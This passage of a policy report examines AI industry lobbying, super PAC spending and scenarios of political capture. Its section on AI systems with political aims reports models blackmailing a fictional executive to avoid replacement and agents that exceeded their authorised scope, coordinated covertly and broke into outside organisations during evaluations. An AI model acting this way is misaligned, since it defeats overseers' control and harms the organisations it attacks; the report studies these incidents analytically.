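No one has to intend this result, so it is not capture as this report uses the term, but it would make capture easier. A company that wanted to weaken a rule would face a public with less money and fewer unions, and a government with less to lose by disappointing that public.

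Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also generate opposition, but he finds almost none in the scenario, where people slide towards disaster without serious conflict. He considers it too technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as what drives society and underrates people's choices about using it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. Jedlička also thinks that people react not only to what has happened but to what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A backlash against AI could therefore come well before workers had lost their leverage.

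This is a good criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it does less damage to the claim that the risk exists, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose several forms of it, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They worry that a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and that a firm that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't. So the same rivalry between companies and states that makes a coup harder drives gradual disempowerment. Whether backlash would be strong enough to overcome this rivalry is an empirical question that neither Jedlička's historical analogies nor the original scenario can settle.

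Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, put another objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. He argued that if people own all the AI systems, they receive the profits, so total human income does not fall. This is right about total income, but if 1% of people owned nearly all the AI systems, a population could have a high average income and very little political equality. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* accordingly doubted that people would become completely powerless, and found the case for concentrated power stronger. Concentrated power is also the more relevant outcome for a study of capture.

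*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that human officials are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI system that really did what people wanted could give them more control over events. It also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

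That guess is based on judgement, not data, but the point about timing is reasonable. The reply depends on whether people could still act once they noticed. If wages fell first and elections kept working normally for another twenty years, voters would have several chances to respond. If the companies that gained from automation acquired political influence faster than voters became alarmed, voters might have only one or two. This is one reason to measure political spending now, while it is still small compared with what these companies could afford later.

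### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people provide a return, as taxpayers and workers, or because people can threaten their hold on power. In their view, AI that could replace labour would resemble oil, because it needs a lot of capital, few people control it, and it produces revenue without the population's help. Governments would then lose their incentive to pay for schools, infrastructure and welfare. Drago and Laine think this has happened in many rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens.

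Most political scientists use "political resource curse" in a narrower sense, to mean that authoritarian countries with a lot of oil are less likely to become democracies. Even this claim is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other long-standing differences between countries. For example, oil might make up more of the economy in countries that were already badly governed. They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general curse. They classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as either unaffected by their resources or helped by them.

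Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, so much of the dataset could not show oil's effects. Haber and Menaldo had also looked at whether oil states became more democratic over time, but not at whether other states did so faster. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person as oil producers.

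They attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until about 1970, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and rulers could use the income to keep taxes low and reward supporters.

If this explanation is right, countries should become more democratic as they lose oil revenue. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 percentage points higher than that trend would imply, on an index from 0 to 1. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Government revenue fell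 by about 10% of national income within a decade, and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling this causal, since other events could have coincided with the peaks. The change also looks smaller in comparison with countries that had no oil, because producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind those countries and only stopped falling further behind after the peak.

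There is decent evidence that oil income has helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980, but it is much less clear how much of this applies to AI.

The finding is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so it is weak evidence about whether a democracy would stop being one. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and its voters decide what to do with it. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are governed as well as Norway was when it found oil. But some AI companies are based in old democracies, for which the oil evidence is more reassuring than alarming.

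Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests that it matters whether AI profits go to governments or to companies. When foreign companies kept the oil money, oil had little visible effect on whether countries democratised. By analogy, an AI boom whose profits stayed with companies would not produce a rentier state, but it might produce the business power Lindblom described, or state capture, since AI companies are often based in the country they want to influence and can spend their profits on its politics. A government that taxed those companies heavily, or took them over, would be closer to a rentier state.

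Advanced AI looks worse than oil wealth because oil rulers still need people to guard the wells and staff the ministries, and still have to worry about revolt. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with roughly equal resource income per person. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the gap by arguing that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt buy off the population with public services. An AI system good enough to detect and suppress unrest would remove that threat, and so the rulers' reason to provide the services. The record of oil states cannot test this, because none of them has had such a system.

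### AI systems with political aims of their own

An AI system might seek influence over public decisions for its own purposes, rather than for the benefit of a person or institution. The standard argument that this is possible, given in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. A capable system with a goal that its operator did not intend would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and prevent its shutdown. Laws on monitoring, shutdown and access to computing power affect both, so the system could seek a weaker AI law for much the same reason that a company does.

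The argument holds only if the system has a persistent goal, recognises that politics affects that goal, and can act on this without detection. Laboratory tests offer limited evidence on the second condition. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan, a crude attempt to influence a decision about their own future. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few options other than blackmail, and Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

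In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their authorised scope during a cyber-security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

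In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

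None of these reports describes a political aim. A government website can be a target for the same reasons as any other website, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests a narrow interest in the test. The incidents show that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission and that their operator may not notice at once, which would help an AI system that had political aims. They are poor evidence about whether any system has such aims, because the tasks were mostly technical and gave agents little reason to contact a legislator.

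Competition could also provide some protection, since one company's AI system could monitor another's. This works only if the monitor does not share the other system's aim, and systems trained on similar data by similar methods might share it. Slow adoption helps more straightforwardly, because an AI system that drafts memos for a legislator, with a person checking each one, has far less scope to act alone than one that runs the office.

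### Early signs

The arguments predict different things, and most of the predicted signs could also have an innocent cause.

| Argument | What should appear early | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | One office alone can change the instructions of AI systems used by the army or police; a developer's internal systems pull far ahead of those it sells; officials or developers refuse independent audits | Ordinary military secrecy; a decision to withhold a dangerous model |
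| Gradual disempowerment | Officials rarely overrule AI advice; laws become harder for people to read; protests and consultations change fewer decisions | The advice is good; laws were getting longer anyway |
| Intelligence curse | Public revenue shifts from wages to a few AI companies; spending on education falls while revenue grows | A temporary boom in profits; fewer children |
| AI system with its own aims | Agents contact officials without instructions, or give different advice when a rule would restrict them | The operator told them to; an unintended lean from training |

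The intelligence curse is the easiest of these to monitor, because governments publish their accounts. As a baseline, Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, compared with about 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise towards those levels, driven mostly by AI companies, would support their account of how governments are funded. It would not show that governments had begun to neglect their citizens, so spending on education and health needs tracking separately.

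Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of gradual disempowerment, including AI's share of national income, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal decisions. They concede that there is often no external reference point for how well a system serves people. A high rate of agreement between officials and an AI adviser could mean deference or good advice. An agency could tell the two apart by having officials record their own view of some cases before they see the AI's advice, then checking how often they change their minds when the advice is wrong.

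Hidden loyalties are the hardest to detect from outside, and there may be little warning. An audit that finds none is reassuring only if the auditors could examine the model's training data and internal workings.

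## Spending records: what AI companies and investors put into lobbying and elections

Money is the easiest route of influence to trace in the United States because lobbying and campaign spending leave public records. Those records are good evidence that the AI industry has built a large political operation in about three years, but much weaker evidence of what that operation has achieved.

### Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta

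The table gives the companies' own reported totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | up to 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | up to 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Meta spends several times as much as any of the others. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it was again the top Big Tech spender in the third quarter of 2026. But much of this spending has little to do with AI models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists children's online safety, privacy and energy among the subjects Meta lobbied on in the second quarter.

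The other three started from almost nothing. PowerMap (2026), an anonymous website, puts OpenAI's spending at $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI spent about $3.75 million and Anthropic about $5.6 million. These sums are still ordinary for large technology firms. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

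Some of the yearly figures are upper limits. OpenAI spent $2.1 million in the first nine months of 2025 and did not pass $1 million in any quarter until 2026, so it spent at most $3.1 million in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's total since 2023 at just over $5.1 million, including $210,000 in 2023. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, which leaves at most $1.8 million for 2024.

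Anthropic's increase in lobbying spending partly reflects its conflicts with the government, as well as a wish to shape AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. It had also been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Any company in that position would have reason to spend more on lobbying.

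The filings don't record which side a company took, so a total for "the AI industry" can add together money spent on opposite sides of the same question. Both Anthropic and Nvidia reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter, but Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued for looser ones.

Lobbyist counts also need careful interpretation. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that six companies, these four plus Alphabet and Microsoft, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) gives 307 for the first quarter, or more than one for every two members of Congress. But 31 of the 324 came from outside firms that worked for two or more of the six, and a lobbyist with twenty clients may spend little time on each.

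### Why one quarter has two totals

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined the third-quarter filings and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million between them. Infobae (2026) gives the three companies' own figures as $1.53 million, $2.11 million and $2.15 million respectively, which total $5.79 million.

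Accounting methods can't explain the gap, although Infobae attributes it to them, because the three figures add up to $5.79 million whichever definition of lobbying each company used. Nvidia used the tax code's definition, and the other two used the lobbying law's. This makes Nvidia's figure slightly less comparable, since the tax definition also covers some state lobbying.

More likely, POGO counted some money twice. When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm files its own report of the fee, and the company is supposed to include the same fee in its total. If a company spends $1 million on its own staff and $400,000 on an outside firm, it reports $1.4 million and the firm reports $400,000. Adding up every filing that names the company then gives $1.8 million.

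Fees paid to outside lobbying firms could explain the $1.7 million gap in the third quarter, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000, according to an article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm. For Nvidia, Infobae gives $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, but its three quarterly totals add up to only $4.7 million. If the extra $1.34 million is outside fees, it comes to about $450,000 a quarter, bringing the total for the three companies to roughly $1.3 million a quarter. To match the gap, outside fees would have to have grown by about a third since the start of the year, which is plausible given how fast all three companies were expanding.

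An older figure seems to have the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for OpenAI's lobbying in the first half of 2025. If OpenAI spent $2.1 million in the first nine months, the $1.8 million figure would leave only $300,000 for the third quarter, much less than the $560,000 it spent in the first. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $2.22 million for the first half of 2026, which matches the company's filings. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that OpenAI's lobbying had grown by about a quarter, but the filings suggest that it nearly doubled.

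For the same reason, POGO's growth rate is more reliable than its total. Spending by the three companies rose sharply from the second quarter to the third in both counts, by 22% in POGO's and 31% in the companies' own reports.

### The $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* has the widest count. It found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government searched the firms' reports for a list of keywords and added up the income on every report that matched.

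This method both overstates and understates AI lobbying. Lobbying firms don't have to divide their income by subject, so if a hospital chain pays $200,000 for help with drug prices, Medicare and a bill on AI diagnosis, all $200,000 counts. The keywords also include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". But the count leaves out reports that companies file on their own lobbying, so it misses everything Meta spends on its own staff. Both errors may be large, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The growth from year to year is more informative, although it is partly due to clients now mentioning AI in requests that used to leave it out.

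Keyword searches can also pick up lobbying unrelated to AI. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, found that nearly all the earlier filings on a policy issue that became important for AI only in mid-2025 concerned financial institutions.

The $130 million also includes spending by opponents of AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to respect its members' copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than three times what it paid in 2024. Organised interests therefore oppose each other on copyright, which is a condition for spending to cancel out in Grossman and Helpman's model. But songwriters have no particular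 reason to lobby about dangerous models or chatbots that give bad medical advice.

The European Union keeps a register in which organisations declare their yearly lobbying budgets. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries for the digital industry and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, about €10 million. The register does not split budgets by subject, so the total is only an upper limit on what these firms spend on AI lobbying in Brussels.

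### Two networks and their donors

AI companies spent much less on lobbying than the industry's investors and executives put into the congressional elections of November 2026. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation.

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its structure resembles that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and one of its two leaders is also Fairshake's spokesman. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes an arm for Democrats called Think Big, an arm for Republicans called American Mission, and an affiliated non-profit called Build American AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, each gave the network $25 million. Those gifts account for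 most of the money its main committee received.

Public First, which wants stricter rules for AI developers, launched a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. *Democratic primacy of 2028* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments in 2026 to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections.

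That restriction does not necessarily limit election spending. Suppose a non-profit has $10 million of its own and plans to spend $6 million on public education and $4 million on elections. If a company gives it $6 million for education only, the non-profit can use the gift for education and move its own $6 million to elections. The condition limits election spending only if the non-profit would otherwise have spent less than the gift on education. It would be wrong to call Anthropic's $40 million campaign spending, but the money may still have affected the campaign.

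Meta put its election money mostly into the states. It set up two committees in 2025. One focuses on California. The other, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates across the country, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Sludge (2026) put Meta's planned spending at $65 million. State legislatures have passed far more AI law than Congress has, and $1 million has much more effect in a state assembly race than in a US Senate race. If Meta spent what it planned, its state campaign may have been comparable in size to either national network, but totals for House and Senate races don't include it.

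Donors also gave to causes broader than AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the elections, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife Anna contributed $50 million. Half of the Brockmans' money went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. MAGA Inc. paid out $471.2 million between January and 23 November 2026, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million, about $224 million of it to help Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

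Musk also owns rocket and car businesses and has strong views on immigration and public spending, so there is no sound way to say what share of his $445 million was about AI. Gifts to a president's super PAC pose the same problem. But a president decides on export controls, federal contracts and whether to challenge state AI laws, so such a gift could benefit an AI company more than any sum spent on congressional races.

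Public First says it spent more than Leading the Future. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is false of these two networks. His claim is closer to the truth if the large personal gifts to Republicans are included, although those donors had many other reasons to give.

### The Bores primary

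The networks spent most heavily in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future named one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models.

According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Using Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending by the two networks, compared with Stan's total of about $23 million. The higher figure may include advertising that the groups did not report as spending for or against a candidate.

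Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but this is poor evidence that money decides elections. The other side spent nearly twice as much and lost, and Lasher had strengths of his own. The seat also did not go to an opponent of AI regulation.

The more important effect may be on other legislators. A state senator considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in a later campaign. If she drops the idea, there will be no record of it, and the super PAC will have influenced her without spending anything on her race. The deterrent would work even if the advertising changed no votes in Manhattan, as long as she believed it had.

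There is also evidence that the attack backfired. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, the race mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

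### The retreat from contested races

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, who compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still had $34 million left.

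Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much voters disliked data centres and AI. This is a reasonable explanation, but a network seeking allies in Congress might prefer safe seats anyway, because their occupants stay for many years and a small sum can earn their goodwill. The network can also use its unspent money as a threat to anyone running in 2028.

The exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million (Bloomberg counts $4.1 million) in the last weeks to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

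Carson said that her defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one race can't establish that. Democrats did well across the country, including in Texas, and the money arrived because Graham was already in trouble. Donors who step in to help struggling candidates will often back losers, even if their money wins those candidates some votes.

### How the totals fit together

Several incompatible totals for the election are in circulation, because each counts a different thing.

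| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in the primaries, from FEC records |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending in 68 House and Senate contests over the whole cycle |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own account |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending, by Bloomberg's count |
| $52.16 million | Everything that Leading the Future's main committee paid out by 14 October |

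The $52.16 million figure is the easiest of these to misread. Libnanews reports that $47 million of it was transfers to other committees, and that the main committee bought no election advertising itself. Adding the $52.16 million to what the network's arms then spent would count much of the money twice, just as adding a lobbying firm's fee to its client's total would. The committee had received $75.98 million by that date, well short of the $140 million in commitments that the network had announced.

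Bloomberg's two figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's $79 million. Part of the gap may come from Public First's non-profit, which can buy advertising about AI policy that does not count as election spending. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which a count of House and Senate races omits. It is unclear from the totals how much of the gap these two explanations cover. For spending on congressional campaigns, $79 million is the better figure, since it counts money by race and doesn't depend on what a network says about itself.

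None of these totals is final. The FEC summary for Leading the Future ends three weeks before the election and excludes the rapid reports committees file on late spending. Stan's article, published two days after the vote, puts the network's remaining cash at just over $20 million and its general-election spending at about $10 million.

### What win rates can't show

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85%) had won when Bloomberg published its tally, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. These win rates do not by themselves show that Leading the Future spent its money better.

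But Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats with a 97% chance of winning, and the other 8 were in races that could go either way. If its money had no effect at all, it should have expected

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.50 = 38.8 + 4 = 42.8 wins.

Its 41 wins are slightly fewer than that, and it would have 43 if its candidates won both undecided races. On these assumptions, the win rate is no evidence that the money helped anyone. Public First's record can also be explained without any effect from its spending. If 5 of its 17 candidates were safe and 12 were in even races, it should have expected 4.85 + 6 = 10.85 wins without spending anything, and it got 10.

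A modest effect would not show up either. In the first example, chance alone would usually move the result by about two wins in either direction. If the network's money had raised its candidates' chances in the 8 close races from 50% to 60%, a large effect, it would have added less than one win on average. It would take about 100 even races for a 10-point improvement to stand out clearly from chance. In practice it would take more, because close races tend to move together when one party has a good year, as Democrats did in 2026.

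Counting seats can also hide where the money went. Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, the source of the $79 million figure, tracks spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups together. Her *Election results* compares what these groups spent in the primaries for 88 seats with who won. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but only 72% of their $133.8 million was spent on the winning side, because they spent much more per seat in the races they lost. A count of backed candidates who won also leaves out Leading the Future's most expensive success, which was helping to defeat a candidate.

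Election spending can influence what winners do even when it doesn't change who wins. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that wants no law needs only 41 reliable senators. A grateful incumbent in a safe seat serves that purpose as well as a newcomer. Public First has the harder task, because it needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

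Politicians the network supported have so far taken mixed positions on AI. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000 from the network's Democratic arm, spoke of protecting innovation, which is close to the network's position. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida with its help, supported state AI regulation, which its funders oppose. They made these statements around an election, when voters were hostile to the industry, and votes on bills will be much better evidence of the money's influence. Interpreting those votes will also require knowing what each legislator thought before receiving the money.

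### What the records leave out

The public can see some of the spending but not who funded it. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Intercept analysis, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules. Non-profits can also run policy ads that don't name a candidate, and Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign of this kind for federal preemption. Public First Action has the same legal form, and the public knows about Anthropic's gifts to it because Anthropic announced them.

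Lobbying reports have a similar gap. A person who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying for a client generally does not have to register, so advice on whom to meet and what to say can go unreported. The AI defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for the company, so those fees do not appear in the public record, as Bloomberg Government notes. No one can estimate total spending on such work from the filings.

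Federal reports also leave out lobbying of state governments. Each state sets its own rules on who must register and what they must report, and some require much less detail than the federal rules. A company that fought AI bills in California and New York would leave records in two systems that are hard to combine. This is a serious gap because states have written most US AI laws.

Companies can also hire people who know how the government works. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the Trump administration complained in 2025 about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. The company also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that OpenAI is a client of the law firm DLA Piper, whose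 head of AI policy was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and where a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee now works. Lobbying totals may include such people's fees or salaries, but they don't include the value of their contacts. Few people understand both AI and government, so some of this hiring would happen even if no company wanted influence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the harm occurs before the hiring, when an official who hopes for such a job is lenient toward a future employer. To detect this leniency, an investigator would have to compare officials' decisions before they left with those of colleagues who stayed.

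Companies also fund research at universities and think tanks without listing it in any lobbying report. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research. Such work may be excellent and badly needed, and nothing suggests that this programme resembled the tobacco industry's hidden funding of science. But the spending records omit both harmful and harmless grants, which makes capture harder to study.

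Favours in kind are even harder to value. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom, one of Trump's priorities, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Some AI companies also hired people close to the administration or promised investments it wanted. Andreessen advises the president. A company could gain more from one such relationship than from a year of registered lobbying, which is a reason not to rank companies' influence by their lobbying totals.

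## Studies of what lobbying achieved in other industries

Estimates of the benefit from lobbying on taxes, energy, banking and other subjects range from nothing detectable to a return of $220 for every dollar spent. Much of this range comes from differences in the kinds of government decision studied, so it matters which of them AI policy resembles.

### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that American campaigns cost about $200 million, while the government decisions supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) showed that the gap remained in 2000, when defence contractors and their staff gave candidates and parties $13.2 million and the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.

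In 1985, the House voted 267 to 146 to keep the sugar subsidy, which was worth about $1.1 billion a year. The industry had contributed $192,000. By one estimate, the House would have voted 210 to 203 to end the subsidy if the industry had given no money.

Other companies did not rush into politics, although they should have if it offered such returns. Companies give to candidates mainly through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations from their managers. In 2000, 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions came near the legal limit of $10,000 per candidate.

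Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that campaign contributions have very little effect on votes in Congress. They reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in about three out of four tests the money had no significant effect or seemed to push votes the wrong way. They then did their own analysis of House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's score, which rates from 0 to 100 how often each member sided with business. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, whereas a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores in other years. This is the fairest of their three comparisons, because companies tend to give to people who already agree with them.

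"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" answers Tullock's question by arguing that most campaign money comes from ordinary people who give for the same reasons they give to charity. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in 2000, so candidates did not need to sell votes to companies. Super PACs did not exist until 2010, and this explanation fits the AI ones badly, since three gifts of $25 million supplied most of the money in Leading the Future's main committee.

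The test also covers only contributions and recorded votes. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on federal lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their PACs gave to candidates, so any benefit is more likely to come from lobbying.

### Tax breaks

The highest estimate of what lobbying earns comes from a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004, which let multinational companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the tax that companies saved, according to their audited disclosures, with what they had spent on lobbying for the break. In total, 93 large companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according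 to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

Tax is one of the few areas where researchers can calculate the return on lobbying, because company accounts show the benefit in dollars. But the result depends on generous assumptions, including that Congress would not have passed the tax break without the lobbying. Supporters in Congress also claimed that the break would create 500,000 jobs, and if Congress would have passed it for that reason alone, the lobbying earned nothing.

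The other assumption is that the companies would otherwise have paid 35%. They owed that tax only when they brought the money home, and they could have left it abroad. A company that brought back $1 billion paid $52.5 million in tax, which is $297.5 million less than at the full rate. If it had left the money abroad, it would have paid no tax on it that year. Its gain was therefore the use of the cash at home, which is harder to value.

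Raquel Alexander and her colleagues also chose a provision that had passed, and they did not claim that other lobbying earns as high a return. Stephen Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether the return is typical. WFIT (2012), a public radio station, reported that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

Even after a large discount, though, the lobbying was probably worth the money. It cost less than half of 1% of the savings. If it raised the chance of the tax break passing by half a percentage point, and the savings are counted at full value, the expected savings covered its cost.

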